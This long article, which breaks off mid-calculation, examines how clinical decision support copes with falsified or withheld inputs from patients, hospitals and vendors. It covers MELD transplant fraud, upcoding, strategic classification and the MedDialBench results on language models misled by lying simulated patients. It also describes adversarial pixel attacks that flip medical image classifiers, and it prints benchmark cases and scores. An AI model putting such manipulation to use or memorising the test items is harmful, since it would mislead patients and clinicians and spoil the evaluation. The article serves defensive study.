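# How clinical decision support should behave when its inputs may be deliberately falsified

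## What decision support takes on trust, and what counts as falsification

Clinical decision support is software that uses patient data to suggest a diagnosis, a risk level or an action. It includes pop-up warnings about drug allergies and chatbots that question patients about dizziness. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists examples such as alerts, reminders, patient summaries and diagnostic support. Newer systems often use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text.

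Clinical decision support software depends on data that others supply. Most suppliers want a correct answer because a patient's health depends on it. But a patient, a carer, a hospital, a device vendor or the maker of another program may gain from a wrong answer, and may change the data to get one. A doctor who suspects this can ring the pharmacy or repeat a blood test. Software does only what its designers have provided for, so they have to decide in advance how it should treat data that may be false.

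### Four kinds of software and their inputs

A rule-based alert applies a fixed condition. One example in the FDA's guidance concerns digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. When a doctor prescribes it, the program looks up the patient's potassium and magnesium and warns if either is low. The program relies on the laboratory values in the record, so if a value belongs to another patient or someone has altered it, the rule still runs normally but can give the wrong result.

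A risk score combines several values into one estimate. The FDA describes a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from body weight, current and past smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker called BNP. A laboratory measures BNP, while smoking history is usually whatever the patient chose to report. The formula gives each input a fixed weight regardless of how it was obtained.

An image reader analyses a scan, for instance by marking a suspected nodule and measuring its size and shape. It assumes that the scan shows the named patient on the stated date, that nobody has edited the file, and that nobody chose this scan from several because it looked the worst.

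A language-model consultation depends almost entirely on one person's account. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a model plays the doctor, asking questions for up to 20 turns and then naming a diagnosis. The test leaves physical examinations and laboratory findings out of the patient's information, so the model has nothing to check the patient's words against.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it turns an instrument's electrical response into a potassium level. Software that takes the finished figure from the record, say 4.0 mmol/L, can fall outside device regulation if it meets further conditions. The FDA made this distinction for another purpose, but it matters here because the second program is one step further from the blood sample and depends on whoever recorded the figure. That program needs *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from, who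 changed it and when.

The FDA recommends that decision support software show clinicians any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". This is sound advice for accidental errors, but it does little against skilled falsification, because a well-chosen false value appears in an intact file and resembles the values the software normally receives.

### False data at the time of use

A *falsified input* is data that someone has knowingly made untrue before it reaches the system. *Withheld information* is true and relevant information that someone knowingly leaves out. Both concern the data about a particular patient when the software runs, and both can occur even if the model is sound. Poisoning of training data is a different problem, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from and can thereby harm every later patient, including those who are honest.

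Machine learning researchers use a broader term than falsification, "adversarial attack". Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, uses it for any method of crafting data to influence the algorithm that processes it, even if the data is entirely true. A clinic that sends an insurer only the most favourable of many genuine scans has attacked the algorithm in this sense, though it has falsified nothing. Finlayson suggests asking of any medical algorithm whether the people who send it data have different incentives from the people who run it, but allows that in many settings the answer may be no, and that other weaknesses of medical machine learning deserve more worry.

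### Three invented cases

An *interested party* is any person or organisation that supplies or can change an input and gains from a particular output. Each of the following three cases includes one. The cases are invented, but each has a real counterpart.

In the opioid renewal case, a patient tells an invented AI renewal service that a month's supply of opioid painkillers is lost and asks for a replacement. Only the patient controls this input, and a patient who is lying gains a second supply to take or sell. A roughly similar service already operates in Utah, where the company Doctronic renews prescriptions by AI, although its drug list excludes controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctronic's system checks an identity document and a selfie, retrieves the patient's existing prescriptions and works through a structured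 questionnaire, according to Medical Economics (2026). The company's co-founder told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the prescriptions come from a shared database connected to about 95% of pharmacies. That database is an *independent source*, a record or measurement that the interested party does not control. It can confirm that a pharmacy dispensed the drug, but not whether the patient later lost the tablets.

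In the transplant case, a hospital enters worse laboratory values than its patient has, which moves the patient up the waiting list for a liver. The values feed the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which ranks patients by their risk of dying while waiting. The hospital controls the entry and gains an organ for its own patient ahead of someone sicker elsewhere. German transplant centres did this in the years around 2012. Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, reports that staff had direct access to the allocation database and could enter manipulated values unnoticed. Personal profit usually could not be shown. Zeier, a hospital kidney specialist, points instead to competition between centres, obedience to heads of department and the pressure of caring for people close to death. "Gain" therefore has to include prestige and even fulfilling the wish to save a patient.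 American programmes also submit the values for their own candidates, but surveyors compare a sample of them with hospital records under the *Member Evaluation Plan* of OPTN, the national transplant network.

In the monitoring case, a vendor gives patients a connected cuff that measures blood pressure and pulse, sends the readings to a clinic's software and collects a fee for every day with a reading. If a patient forgets the cuff, the vendor earns nothing that day unless it sends a reading anyway, which it can do because it controls both the device and the data link. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, also ties payment to days with readings, but in bands. Noridian's *Remote Physiologic Monitoring (RPM)*, a billing notice from a Medicare contractor, lists one code for 2–15 days and another for 16–30. Medicare paid more than $500 million for remote monitoring in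 2024, according to HHS OIG's *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. An earlier report from the same office, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) summarises, mentions companies that enrol patients through unsolicited contact and then bill for monitoring that mostly never happens. The hypothetical vendor goes further than billing for missing readings, because it fabricates them.

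### Five causes that look alike

A *discrepancy* is a conflict between two inputs, or between an input and what is physically plausible, whatever its cause. Suppose each case produces one. The pharmacy database shows that a month's supply of opioid tablets was dispensed nine days ago, but the patient reports having none. A transplant candidate's creatinine, a blood marker that rises as the kidneys fail, jumps from normal to 2.9 mg/dL within a week. The cuff transmits a resting pulse of exactly 60 every morning for three weeks. Each of these discrepancies has at least five possible explanations.

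| Cause | No tablets left | Creatinine of 2.9 | Pulse always 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The pharmacy logged a bag that nobody collected | A clerk typed 2.9 for 0.9 | A fault resends the last stored value |
| Honest but unusual case | A house fire destroyed the tablets | The kidneys failed within days | A pacemaker holds the pulse at 60 |
| Withheld information | The tablets are gone, but the patient leaves out a second doctor's prescription | The value is real, but the hospital leaves out a newer, better one | The readings are real, but the vendor drops the evening ones, which vary |
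| Exaggeration | Six tablets fell in the sink, and the patient says all of them did | The laboratory found 2.4, and the hospital enters 2.9 | The patient used the cuff on 12 mornings, and the vendor fills in the other nine |
| Deliberate falsification | The tablets are in a drawer | The kidneys are healthy, and someone made the figure up | Nobody wore the cuff at all |

Honest error is common. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that pharmacists frequently find discrepancies when patients move between hospitals, surgeries and pharmacies. A drug that a specialist stopped last month can still be listed as active in the dispensing data, so a patient who truthfully denies taking it contradicts the record.

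An *honest but unusual case* is a true account or measurement that looks false because the patient's illness, body or circumstances are rare. For example, people with little muscle produce less creatinine, so a correct result can make their kidneys look healthier than they are. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* gives this as the reason the older liver score underestimated the danger to many women and the current version adds 1.33 points for female candidates. A doctor who insists that such a patient is sicker than the results suggest is telling the truth, but a doctor trying to move a patient up the waiting list unfairly would make the same claim.

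Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference between withholding and falsifying with a simulated patient who has a harmless inner-ear disorder that causes brief spells of spinning. In one version, the patient conceals how brief the spells are. In the other, the patient adds slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain. The invented symptoms harm the model's diagnoses more than the concealment does. A good question might fill the gap left by concealment, but invented symptoms give the model specific, false information to reason from.

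Exaggeration is hard to classify because it starts from something true. It counts as falsification if whoever reports it knows it is wrong. A patient who rates back pain at ten out of ten may believe it, and a sincere overstatement is not a falsified input. A hospital that changes a recorded value from 2.4 to 2.9 knows the new value is wrong, so the entry is falsified even though the patient is ill.

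Published rates do little to separate these causes. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60–81% of patients report having withheld relevant information from clinicians, and other work that finds exaggeration or fabrication in 15–50% of clinical assessments, depending on the context. The first range counts patients who have ever withheld information, so it doesn't give the share of consultations in which this happens, and the second range doesn't separate exaggeration from fabrication.

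Software receives only the discrepancy. The figure 2.9 is the same in every row of the table, and software cannot work out a motive from it. More data can narrow the possible explanations. A repeat blood test would rule out the typing error, and a note of a pacemaker would explain the pulse. But even proof that a value is untrue doesn't show whether anyone knew. The US inspector general's office, which had far more data than a single clinic has, looked for billing patterns such as several monitoring devices in a month for one patient. It concluded only that the practices behind them "warrant further scrutiny". The office also wrote that its measures "do not confirm" fraud, which would take further investigation to establish. ChartSpan's *What the OIG's Remote Patient Monitoring Report Shows* quotes this passage. (ChartSpan is a vendor with an interest in that reading, but the words are the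 inspector general's.) In Germany, investigators had patient files and the powers of a prosecutor. Inspectors reported signs of "systematic and deliberate misstatements" at four centres, but a court acquitted the former head of transplant surgery at one of them, Göttingen, of all charges in 2015, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*.

A *flag* is a notice from the system that input data may be unreliable. A *false accusation* means treating or describing an honest person or organisation as having falsified data. A badly worded or badly handled flag can become a false accusation.

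### Two ways to fail

The system can err by accepting false information or by rejecting true information. In the opioid renewal, accepting a false story puts surplus opioids into a home or onto the street, while rejecting a true one leaves a patient in pain and perhaps in withdrawal. In the transplant case, either error may lead to a death, because a false value can push a sicker patient down the list and a patient's real, sudden decline can be mistaken for falsification. If the clinic's software accepts made-up pulse readings, a patient who stopped measuring weeks ago appears stable, and if it discards real readings, the clinic misses a warning.

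Refusing everything doubtful is therefore not a safe choice, since patients can also come to harm when they go without a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes a related point about renewals in general, citing an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. That figure covers far more than wrongly refused requests.

A system that believes everyone or no one eliminates one failure but accepts the other in full. How well a system between these extremes works depends on two quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in a given setting in which the input is falsified. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases in which the input is falsified. When falsification is rare, this value can be low even for a good detector.

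Designers first work out who could gain from false data in their setting and how current models respond to it. The software then checks doubtful inputs against independent sources. If a conflict remains, the next step is to estimate how likely falsification is before choosing an action. One option is *deferral*, in which the system passes the decision to a named human and gives its reasons. Somebody also has to decide how the system words its doubt and how to protect the honest people it will sometimes flag. Testing covers all of these steps, both before the software goes into use and for as long as it is used.

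## Working out who could gain from false data

Designers can start with a table of incentives that lists every input the software reads. For each input, they record who writes it, who can change it before the software reads it, what output those people want, what they would have to spend or risk to falsify it, and whether anyone else measures the same thing. The table has a row for each input, not each person, because a hospital that can't plausibly alter a patient's age may find it easy to alter a laboratory value. Here are two inputs from each of the three invented cases.

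| Input | Who writes it | Who can change it | What they want | What falsifying costs | Who else measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid renewal: "I lost the tablets" | Patient | Patient, or a carer using the account | A second month's supply | A sentence of typing, and perhaps future access to the drug | Nobody |
| Opioid renewal: date of last dispensing | Pharmacy | Pharmacy staff | Nothing obvious | A false stock record and a risk to their licence | The insurer that paid |
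| Transplant: creatinine | Hospital laboratory | Laboratory staff, and whoever copies the figure into the allocation database | A higher place on the list | One keystroke, and a career if it comes out | An outside laboratory, if someone sends a sample |
| Transplant: dialysis in the past week, yes or no | Transplant coordinator | Any colleague with a login | A much higher place on the list | One tick, with the same risk to a career | The dialysis unit's log and the insurer's bills |
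| Monitoring: pulse | Cuff | Vendor, or a patient who lends out the cuff | For the vendor, a day's fee | Almost nothing once the code exists, but fines if caught | The clinic, at the next visit |
| Monitoring: time of the reading | Vendor's server | Vendor | A fee for a day with no reading | The same | The patient's phone, if it keeps a log |

The dialysis row shows why small fields should have their own rows. The older MELD formula adds 9.57 times the natural logarithm of creatinine, and it scores a patient on dialysis as if their creatinine were 4.0 mg/dL, the maximum. Changing a creatinine of 2.4 to 2.9 adds about 2 points, while ticking the dialysis box for a patient whose creatinine is 1.0 adds about 13, on a scale from 6 to 40.

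The last column depends on whom the designers suspect. The hospital's own laboratory system is an independent source if one coordinator deliberately enters a false figure, but not if the whole department is involved. Designers also tend to overlook their own employer. A renewal service that charges for each prescription gains from approving requests, and it also writes the questions that patients answer.

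### When falsifying pays

A simple inequality connects the columns. Falsifying pays when

G > C + p × F

where G is the gain, C is the cost of doing it, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Suppose the monitoring vendor earns $2 a day for each of 500 patients, and each patient forgets the cuff five days a month. Filling the gaps brings in $5,000 a month and costs almost nothing. If exposure would cost the vendor $1 million, cheating stops paying once the monthly chance of detection passes 0.5%. The clinic can push that chance up by comparing readings with its own. The payer can shrink the gain by changing the fee. Under Medicare's bands, a third day of readings in a month earns nothing that the second has not already earned, so the temptation gathers at the edges of the bands.

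C includes the discomfort of acting against one's conscience, which can depend on the method of falsification. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson expects that many doctors who would hesitate to send an insurer another patient's scan would be comfortable with subtler steps, such as rotating a genuine one. G includes relief from pain, and a patient in withdrawal may give little weight to a penalty that would come next month. The inequality is therefore better for ranking inputs by how tempting they are to falsify than for predicting what a particular person will do.

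### When people know the rule

The inequality treats the software's rule as fixed. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how to choose a rule when people will change their data in response to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-player game. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees the rule and may alter his data, which reduces his payoff by an amount both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he alters the data only if that turns a rejection into an acceptance and the reduction is less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to be right for the original data.

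Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule fill the attic with unread books. These parents have not lied, and the paper defines gaming as behaviour within the rules. But the same calculation applies to lying if the expected penalty is also counted against the gain.

Jury's remedy is to move the threshold. Suppose a transplant programme wants to give priority to patients with a true creatinine above 2.0, and hospitals will risk adding up to 0.5. In theory, a threshold of 2.5 then works perfectly: every hospital whose patient is truly above 2.0 can reach it by cheating, and no other hospital can. But this assumes that every hospital cheats. A hospital that truthfully reports 2.3 loses its patient's priority because the threshold was raised to offset cheating by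 others. Later theorists have dropped the assumption that everyone is strategic, according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024). *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Milli and colleagues with showing that robustness to manipulation can burden groups unequally.

Another remedy is to let the software abstain, for instance on values between 2.0 and 2.5. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) proves that optimal abstention never increases the decision maker's losses. Abstention can also deter manipulation if manipulating is difficult enough.

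Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. They tested their own method on 7,076 user tips from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, and simulated spammers who adapt to the filter. The method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little and its cost function, which models how hard it is for them to adapt, was somewhat wrong. However, the method is efficient only for certain kinds of cost function. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

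*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) models how much an organisation would inflate the inputs to a risk score. It studies Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers more for patients whose recorded diagnoses make them look sicker. When the score has a single input, an organisation that inflates it by an amount *a* gains θ*a*, at a cost of ½*ha*², where θ is the input's weight in the score and *h* measures how hard the input is to inflate. The best amount for the organisation is therefore *a* = θ/*h*, so doubling the input's weight doubles the inflation.

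Medicare has responded by deleting diagnoses that insurers seemed to overuse, such as protein-calorie malnutrition, and by giving diabetes the same weight with or without complications. Kaur and colleagues show that deleting an input only because people can manipulate it is generally not the best policy. An easily inflated input can be worth keeping if it predicts well and the other inputs are about as easy to inflate, but it should be dropped if a substitute is harder to inflate. Their case study uses simulated inflation, so it tests the method and doesn't measure anyone's conduct. In the transplant case, their result suggests looking for a substitute for the dialysis tick, such as the dialysis unit's own log, before dropping dialysis from the score.

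### What patients hide, and why

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 US adults in two online surveys whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the younger sample (average age 36), 81.1% had done so, compared with 61.4% in the sample aged 50 and over. Most often they had kept quiet about disagreeing with the clinician's advice or not understanding it. Fewer had hidden facts that a prescribing system needs. In the younger sample, 15.5% had deliberately left out a medicine they took and 13.9% had concealed taking someone else's prescription drug. In the older sample, the figures were 10.4% and 8.8%.

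People most often withheld information because they didn't want to be judged or lectured. The younger sample gave this reason for 81.8% of the things they had hidden, and the older sample for 64.1%. Embarrassment was a reason for 60.9% and 49.9%, respectively. Many people also didn't want to take up more of the clinician's time. Those in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something, so a system that treats gaps in a patient's account as a sign of bad faith would affect sicker patients most.

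The survey may underestimate or overestimate how often patients hide things from doctors. Its samples were not representative, and people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from researchers. But AJMC's *Most patients have held back the truth from doctors* reports commentator Elstein's objection that asking whether patients have "ever" withheld something may exaggerate the problem. The 13 reasons in the main results don't include getting a drug or money, so the finding that shame is common doesn't show that greed is rare. Elstein also suggests that patients may disclose more to an impersonal questionnaire. If so, they might tell a renewal service things they don't tell a doctor, provided its questions don't sound like a lecture.

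Estimates of feigned or exaggerated symptoms vary with the setting. Mittenberg and colleagues (2002) surveyed US specialists in neuropsychology, who test memory and thinking, about some 33,500 cases a year. The specialists judged malingering or exaggeration probable in 29% of personal injury cases, 30% of disability cases and 8% of ordinary medical cases. That pattern fits the inequality, since an injury claim can bring in money that a routine referral usually doesn't. But the figures are professional impressions that nobody checked against the truth. For cases with money at stake, Larrabee and colleagues put the rate at 40%, give or take 10 points, while Young's review arrived at 15%, give or take 15. Researchers still disagree about the rate, partly because they differ on how much exaggeration counts as malingering. None of these figures fits an online renewal service, because neuropsychologists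 don't select its users.

Carers can supply false accounts too, in rare cases by inventing a child's illness.

### Hospitals, clinicians and insurers

In the German transplant scandal, the false entries included dialysis that patients had never had. The penalty was also weak, since falsifying waiting-list data was not in itself a crime in Germany when the Göttingen surgeon's department did it. Parliament made it one only in 2013. In the inequality, G was a patient's life and a department's reputation, C was a few keystrokes, and both p and F were small. Zeier describes loyalty to department heads and pity for dying patients, which explains why conscience didn't add much to C. Some of the people involved could feel they were doing right by their own patient.

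Billing provides far more data. Upcoding means recording a more serious diagnosis or a more expensive service than the facts support. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that risk scores in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar patients in the traditional programme. An automatic cut removes most of the difference, and the remaining 4% or so costs $22 billion. In 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20% above the traditional programme's, while 16% of members were in plans where the difference was smaller than the automatic cut.

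The industry disputes the size of the gap. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the lobby group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by Medicare officials that puts it at only 1.5–2%. USC Schaeffer's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes an advocacy campaign to discredit the commission's estimates. Neither figure measures the rate of falsification, because MedPAC lists fuller record-keeping as well as fraud among the causes of the gap and says the available data often make it impossible to separate them.

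Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, tried to separate them with a neat piece of reasoning. A real disease raises the risk of death, but a false code for it doesn't. Suppose a diagnosis raises yearly mortality by 20 percentage points in the traditional programme, where insurers have no reason to inflate it, but patients with the same code in a private plan die only 15 points more often than similar patients without it. If a quarter of the codes are false, that is exactly what one would see: (20 − 15) / 20 = 25%. In full, the estimate is

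misreporting rate = (expected effect − observed effect) / effect of the disease in people without the code

and it adjusts for age, sex, race and earlier diagnoses.

They applied this method to people who had switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, whose earlier diagnoses were recorded without the incentive to falsify. The estimated rate of false codes was clearly above zero for two diagnoses that raise the insurer's payment and indistinguishable from zero for two that don't. For the leading paid diagnosis, two of the five insurers examined separately had rates significantly different from zero. A standard anomaly detector failed on the same data because false codes look like ordinary ones.

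The contrast between paid and unpaid diagnoses is strong evidence that money influences which diagnoses are recorded, but weaker evidence of lying. If a private plan screens more people and finds milder disease, its coded patients will also die less often than expected, and the formula will count some true diagnoses as false. The method also can't show who knew a diagnosis was false. It estimates a rate for an organisation but can't identify individual false records, as bedside software would need to do.

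Hospitals upcode too. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an estimate that upcoding of inpatient stays brought hospitals an extra $14.6 billion in 2019. This also affects clinical software that reads the same records, because a heart failure code that someone added for payment changes a risk score in the same way as any other heart failure code.

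Doctors often distort records for the patient's benefit. Wynia and colleagues surveyed 720 US doctors in 1998, and 39% admitted that in the past year they had at least sometimes exaggerated a condition, changed a billing diagnosis or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, to help patients get insurance coverage. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder practice. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to refuse the combination, and to list the component diseases instead. Every code on the resulting claim is true, but the claim leaves out information, and the omission may get the patient treated.

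### Vendors

The table does not cover the best-known vendor case. Practice Fusion, a US maker of electronic health records, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer in return for letting it influence the design of an alert that prompted doctors to consider treatments for pain. The patient data was genuine, so a list of inputs would not reveal the manufacturer's influence. Designers also need to ask who wrote each rule, who paid for it and who can change it.

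Magellan Diagnostics, which makes devices that measure lead in blood, is a closer parallel to the monitoring vendor. In 2024 it agreed to pay $42 million to resolve US criminal charges that it had concealed a malfunction that made results too low. The company withheld information about the fault, and a doctor's software would have received the low readings as ordinary data. The hypothetical vendor's conduct is cruder because it makes up the readings. It is also easier, since a false resting pulse only has to be similar to the previous day's.

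### Software that writes the record

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the medical record. Some also suggest billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites American Medical Association surveys in which 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21% in 2024. According to *Policy brief*, an article on a "coding arms race", companies used to sell these tools by promising doctors less paperwork, and now they also promise hospitals more revenue.

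The best-controlled evidence shows that AI scribes have a modest effect on billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compares 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units by which Medicare prices a doctor's work) a week. UCSF, whose researchers did the study, puts the increase at 5.8%, or about $3,044 a year per doctor. Visits rose by 2.8%, so roughly half of the increase came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per visit. Insurers didn't deny a larger share of claims, which is mildly reassuring, though an insurer can approve a claim without learning whether the note was true.

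Other figures are larger and harder to interpret. Trilliant Health found that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points from 2018 to 2024 at six health systems with AI scribes. It describes no comparison group, and national billing rules changed in 2021. Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because unrelated hospitals would have had to conspire. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports an analysis of Blue Cross Blue Shield claims that linked $663 million of inpatient spending to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. The hospitals' trade body, AHA, calls claims that these tools have raised coding intensity unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and points to an ageing population. Insurers pay these bills and hospitals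 collect them, so an incentive table for this debate would include both.

A higher code may also be the correct one. Doctors who write notes at the end of a long day leave things out, and a scribe that captures them makes the record more accurate while raising the bill. GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy, and adds that some tools don't keep the recording, so the hospital has nothing to check the note against. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* quotes a specialist who thinks the outcome depends on how the tools are tuned. The incentive table therefore lists the scribe as the note's writer, and the scribe's maker and the reviewing doctor as able to change it. If the maker tunes the scribe to favour severe wording, knowing this will make some notes untrue, those notes are falsified inputs, even though the doctor who signs them may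 not know.

### Is medicine unusually exposed?

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) argued that medicine is especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Large sums depend on diagnoses, and many people handle the data. Experts often disagree about the right answer, so a small change to a borderline scan is hard to prove. Scans are taken in standard positions, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for changes in angle or light. Many image-reading models share a few basic designs, so an attack on one may work on another. Hospitals update software slowly, and their record systems have no common way to verify that a file is intact.

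They backed the argument with successful attacks on three image readers they built themselves, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. In an example from the 2019 article, the software rates a harmless mole as benign with over 99% confidence. After a change to the pixels that is invisible to the human eye, it rates the same mole as malignant with 100% confidence.

The 2019 article also noted that nobody had yet found such sophisticated attacks in health care. Its evidence of motive came from billing, and that part of the argument has held up well. Upcoding still costs Medicare billions, and companies now sell software partly on its ability to raise revenue, much as Finlayson expected. The evidence for image attacks is weaker. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises later research that found medical images significantly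 more vulnerable than everyday photographs, but that is a laboratory result and doesn't show that anyone has used such an attack for gain. In 2019, Finlayson called the image scenario hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals, though he thought that would probably change.

The inequality suggests another reason why so few cases are on record. Hiding a pattern in a scan takes expertise, and anyone caught doing it has plainly committed fraud. Choosing the best of several genuine scans or falsely ticking a box for dialysis takes seconds, and the person who does it can claim it was a judgement call or a mistake. As long as people can falsify data in these easier ways, a hospital with a limited budget should protect its tick boxes and free-text fields before it tries to guard against invisible noise in its images.

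## How current systems respond to false information

Fixed rules and formulas can't assess whether the information entered is true. A language model could in principle detect inconsistencies in an account, and researchers have run several large tests of whether models do this. The tests included lying patients, invented details in case notes, patients who won't accept a refusal, and doctors who argue for a wrong diagnosis.

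### Patients who conceal and patients who invent

MedDialBench, by Luo and colleagues, is the most detailed test of how models diagnose patients who lie. Five models played the doctor, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient, following a script for each case. The test uses 85 of an initial 107 cases from clinical skills examinations, keeping only those that at least one of the doctor models could diagnose by talking to a cooperative patient.

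The scripts varied five things: the truth and consistency of the patient's account, their understanding of the illness, their clarity, their openness and their attitude. Each had a mild and a severe form, making ten behaviours. A cooperative patient and six combinations of two severe behaviours brought the total to 17 versions of each case. Each of the five doctor models was tested on all 17 versions of all 85 cases, producing 7,225 dialogues. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for four of the 17 versions.

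| Model playing the doctor | Cooperative patient | Patient withholds | Patient fabricates | Patient does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 63.5 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 32.9 |

Fabrication by patients lowered diagnostic accuracy by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points, depending on the model, while withholding information lowered it by 5.9 to 14.1. Fabrication was the only one of the ten single behaviours with a statistically significant effect on all five models. Skill at diagnosis gave little protection, since Gemini, the most accurate model with cooperative patients, lost the most accuracy and fell behind GPT-5.4.

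The models' performance fell by only 3.1 points on average when patients occasionally contradicted themselves. Incoherent speech did not lower it, because the patients still conveyed the facts.

### Why longer questioning recovers facts but doesn't remove lies

Luo and colleagues also measured the share of each case's key facts that came out in the conversation. When patients withheld information, that share fell by about 8 percentage points and accuracy fell by 9.9. When patients fabricated information, the share fell by only 6 points, but accuracy fell by 22.4. The models in the fabrication cases received nearly as many of the key facts as usual, but they also received false ones and reasoned from both.

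In one case, a patient with haemophilia bled after a tooth extraction and concealed easy bruising, swollen joints and a family history. The models diagnosed bleeding caused by the extraction, which was reasonable given the information they had. Asking "Do you bruise easily?" might have changed the diagnosis. Further questions help less when a patient invents a symptom, because the same patient answers them.

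The length of each model's questioning gives some support to this explanation. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek usually questioned patients for 17 or 18 turns, while Claude and Gemini stopped after 9 to 11. When patients both withheld information and tried to dominate the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost fewer key facts, and their accuracy fell by 9.5 and 11.7 points, compared with 14.1 and 16.5 for the other two. But when patients only withheld information, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Claude's by 9.4, although DeepSeek questioned them for about twice as long. The evidence that long questioning recovers facts is therefore better than the evidence that it recovers the diagnosis. False statements led to wrong diagnoses in 22–32% of dialogues, and longer questioning had no visible benefit. These percentages are rough because two models judging the same dialogues agreed only moderately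 on which errors the false statements had caused.

A well-chosen question can still lead to the right diagnosis when a patient lies. One simulated patient had fever, stiff muscles and confusion from a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic drug haloperidol, but also falsely reported a headache and a painful neck, which suggest meningitis. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. The fifth, Claude, asked which medicines the patient took, learned about the haloperidol and diagnosed the reaction correctly. The question worked because the script didn't have the patient lie about medicines. A pharmacy record would have supplied the same fact without relying on the patient.

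### The vertigo case

The patient in the vertigo case is a 59-year-old man with the harmless inner-ear disorder mentioned earlier. His spell of spinning began when he moved his head at bedtime, lasted about three minutes and resolved completely, which suggests an ear problem. A longer attack with no trigger would suggest a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede a stroke.

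All five models diagnosed this man correctly when he cooperated, when he only fabricated information, and when he only withheld information, but four of the five diagnosed a TIA when he did both.

In the fabricating version, the patient first says the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes and that he still feels a little off, but he corrects himself when the doctor persists. In the withholding version, he hides nine of 15 key facts, including the short duration and the head movement, but reveals them if the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and reassures him. But when he does both, the false duration enters the conversation and he no longer volunteers the correction. The information available to the models then describes a sudden, fairly long attack in a man of 59, which could reasonably be interpreted as a TIA.

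Only Qwen got the diagnosis right. It asked whether the attack had started just after he moved his head, for instance by rolling over in bed, and he confirmed it. Qwen then carried out an imaginary positional test, which brought the spinning back. The test is less convincing because the benchmark gives the patient no examination findings, so the patient model presumably made up the result. The paper is also inconsistent about what the man falsified. In the main text he invents slurred speech and blurred vision, but the appendix lists only the contradictions and the inflated duration. If he did report slurred speech, suspecting a TIA was the safe response.

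The same interaction appears across the 85 cases. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 78.8% with cooperative patients, 56.5% with fabricators and 68.9% with withholders. If the two behaviours did their damage independently, accuracy with patients who did both would be

56.5% × 68.9% / 78.8% = 49.4%

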